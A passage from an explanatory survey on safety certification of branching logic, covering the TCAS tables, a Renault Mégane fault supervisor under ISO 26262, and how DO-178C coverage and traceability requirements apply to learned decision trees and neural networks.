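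Engineers without training in formal methods successfully reviewed and corrected these tables, and Craigen and colleagues report that the engineers found the tables more readable than logical formulas. The committee stopped work on a competing English version. Leveson reported errors in the pseudocode. According to *TCAS specification*, a set of university course notes, the US aviation authority adopted the new specification, which is about 400 pages long, as the official one. An assessor could read any one table fairly quickly, but understanding how the tables work together is a much larger task.

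An independent comparison of the tables with the pseudocode was expected to take 15 person-years and had not produced results when the survey appeared. Even a perfect match would not show that the logic is right for real traffic, because both descriptions could specify the same false alarms. An airline pilot told Craigen that TCAS still gave too many false alarms near busy airports, where a rapidly climbing aircraft could set off the warning in another aircraft that was flying level.

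### A supervisor in a self-driving car

The software that Conejo and colleagues installed in a Renault Mégane is a more recent example of branching logic derived from a safety analysis. They followed ISO 26262, the standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard in each driving situation by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well people can control the hazard. These ratings determine a safety integrity level, of which D is the strictest. In the Mégane, a failure to keep to the planned speed and path was rated B in one situation and D on a busy one-lane road with pedestrians in bad weather. The level depends on the hazard, so writing the controller as a tree does not lower it.

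The fault trees were converted automatically, but engineers still had to define how the car detects each fault. The test for excessive speed initially caused many false alarms. When the navigation software lowered the target speed for a sharp curve, the car briefly exceeded the new target because no car can slow down instantly. The engineers had to allow the excess for a short time, but a longer allowance would have delayed genuine alarms.

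Conejo and colleagues then deliberately caused faults in 80 tests, 47 with a single fault and 33 with several. The supervisor identified the correct fault in 94% of cases on average, usually within about 0.1 to 0.15 seconds. For one kind of fault, it reported normal operation 6% of the time. These results do not support their claim that the design inherently guarantees functional safety because it comes from the safety analysis. The behaviour tree can reproduce the analysis exactly and still respond wrongly if the test at one of its leaves fails to detect the fault.

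The supervisor also detects only one fault at a time, because it stops checking at the first hazard it finds. A second fault might make the chosen response unsafe. For example, an emergency stop is a poor response if the brakes have also failed. Checking the hazards with the strictest ratings first reduces this danger but does not remove it.

Engineers wrote the logic in all of these projects. The projects are evidence that assessors can work with branching logic on an industrial scale, but they do not show that a tree learned from data can pass a safety assessment. A learned tree would have to meet standards written for software that people design.

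### What DO-178C requires

To approve software, Asmis writes, regulators need evidence that it meets its requirements and does nothing unsafe. DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, breaks this down into specific objectives. It assigns software to five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. More objectives apply at levels closer to A.

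Developers must test the software against its requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests executed. The standard uses three measures. Statement coverage is complete when the tests have run every statement, and decision coverage is complete when every decision has come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision affects the outcome on its own.

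A decision tree makes all three easy to achieve. These four tests reach all four leaves of the original car-following tree:

| Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Leaf reached | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | brake |
| 25 | 8 | 2 | brake |
| 60 | 8 | 3 | coast |
| 60 | 0 | 4 | accelerate |

Every branch leads to a leaf, so the four tests also take all six branches. Each node has only one condition, which alone decides the outcome, so the tests also satisfy MC/DC. The car's separate distance module contains the decision "*c* > 5 and *d* < 40", which needs three tests: one where both conditions hold, one where only the first fails, and one where only the second fails. Hoover and colleagues show how to generate code from a decision table, together with tests that satisfy MC/DC.

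The purpose of measuring coverage is to find code that no requirement explains. Suppose the car's only requirement is "brake when the gap is under 20 metres and the closing speed is over 2 m/s", and a tester derives three tests from it:

- At 5 metres and 8 m/s, the car brakes in leaf 1.
- At 15 metres and 8 m/s, it brakes in leaf 2.
- At 15 metres and 3 m/s, it accelerates in leaf 4, so the test fails.

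No test reaches leaf 3, the leaf that makes the car coast. The developers have to find out whether a requirement for coasting is missing or the leaf should not be there.

Engineers learn almost nothing about a neural network from code coverage, because the code repeats the same multiplications and additions for every input. The behaviour depends on the weights, so a network that steers correctly can run exactly the same code as one that steers into a wall. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, cite a study in which a single random input achieved 100% code coverage.

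The advantage of a tree depends on how a programmer stores it. dtControl writes each test as an if-statement, so the branches are visible to a coverage tool. A programmer could instead put the thresholds and actions in a data file and write a short loop that looks them up. One or two tests would then cover the whole loop, whatever the tree contains. DO-178C requires developers to verify all the behaviour that the data in such a file can cause. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for the weights of a large network. For a small tree, the leaf-by-leaf check completes most of this verification.

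Even full test coverage of an if-else tree does not show that its thresholds are safe. The four tests above also pass with the 40-metre threshold, at which the car can hit the lorry.

### Tracing a learned threshold

DO-178C also requires traceability, meaning that developers can follow each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. Dmitriev and colleagues regard this as practically impossible for a neural network, because nobody can assign individual weights to individual functions. They propose treating the trained network itself as a low-level requirement, from which programmers write the code. The objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at Level D, the lowest level at which a failure affects safety, so the proposal solves the problem there but not at Levels A to C.

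A decision tree is easier to trace to requirements, but learning the tree from data makes this harder. The test "*d* < 10" traces to a requirement if an engineer chose the 10-metre threshold to meet a stated minimum distance. In the earlier example, an algorithm learned the threshold from recordings of good drivers, so the test traces only to those recordings.

Developers can declare the threshold a derived requirement, the standard's term for one that does not follow from a higher-level requirement. They must submit derived requirements to the system safety assessment, so somebody has to examine whether 10 metres is safe. This is manageable for the car's three thresholds, but the heating controller with 1,646 leaves has 1,645 inner nodes, and an assessor could hardly consider a separate justification for each.

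The Darlington redesign suggests a way to reduce this work. Its engineers specified constants as ranges and proved each property for the whole range, so they could later change a value within the range without a new proof. The same can work for a learned threshold. The proof for the six-leaf tree holds for any coasting threshold of at least 52 metres, provided the closing speed never exceeds 20 m/s. The requirement could be "the car coasts only at gaps of at least 52 metres". A learned threshold of 57 would trace to that requirement, and the proof would still hold if retraining changed the value to 61. If retraining produced 49, a program could reject the tree automatically.

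Where thresholds do need individual justifications, an assessor can sample them, as the Canadian regulator did with its slice. If 10% of the justifications were inadequate, a random sample of 50 would have about a 0.5% chance of including no inadequate ones. Such a sample would detect careless work but would probably miss a single bad threshold among 1,645.

DO-178C does not address machine learning specifically, so it has no separate category for a learned tree. In 2021, a joint committee of the aviation standards bodies SAE (United States) and EUROCAE (Europe) published a report on where existing standards do not fit machine learning. Dmitriev and colleagues expected that agreeing on a new standard could take many years. For cars, Conejo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no standard was dedicated to the safety of fully autonomous vehicles, and that UL 4600, a newer standard used mainly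 in the United States, was one attempt to fill the gap.
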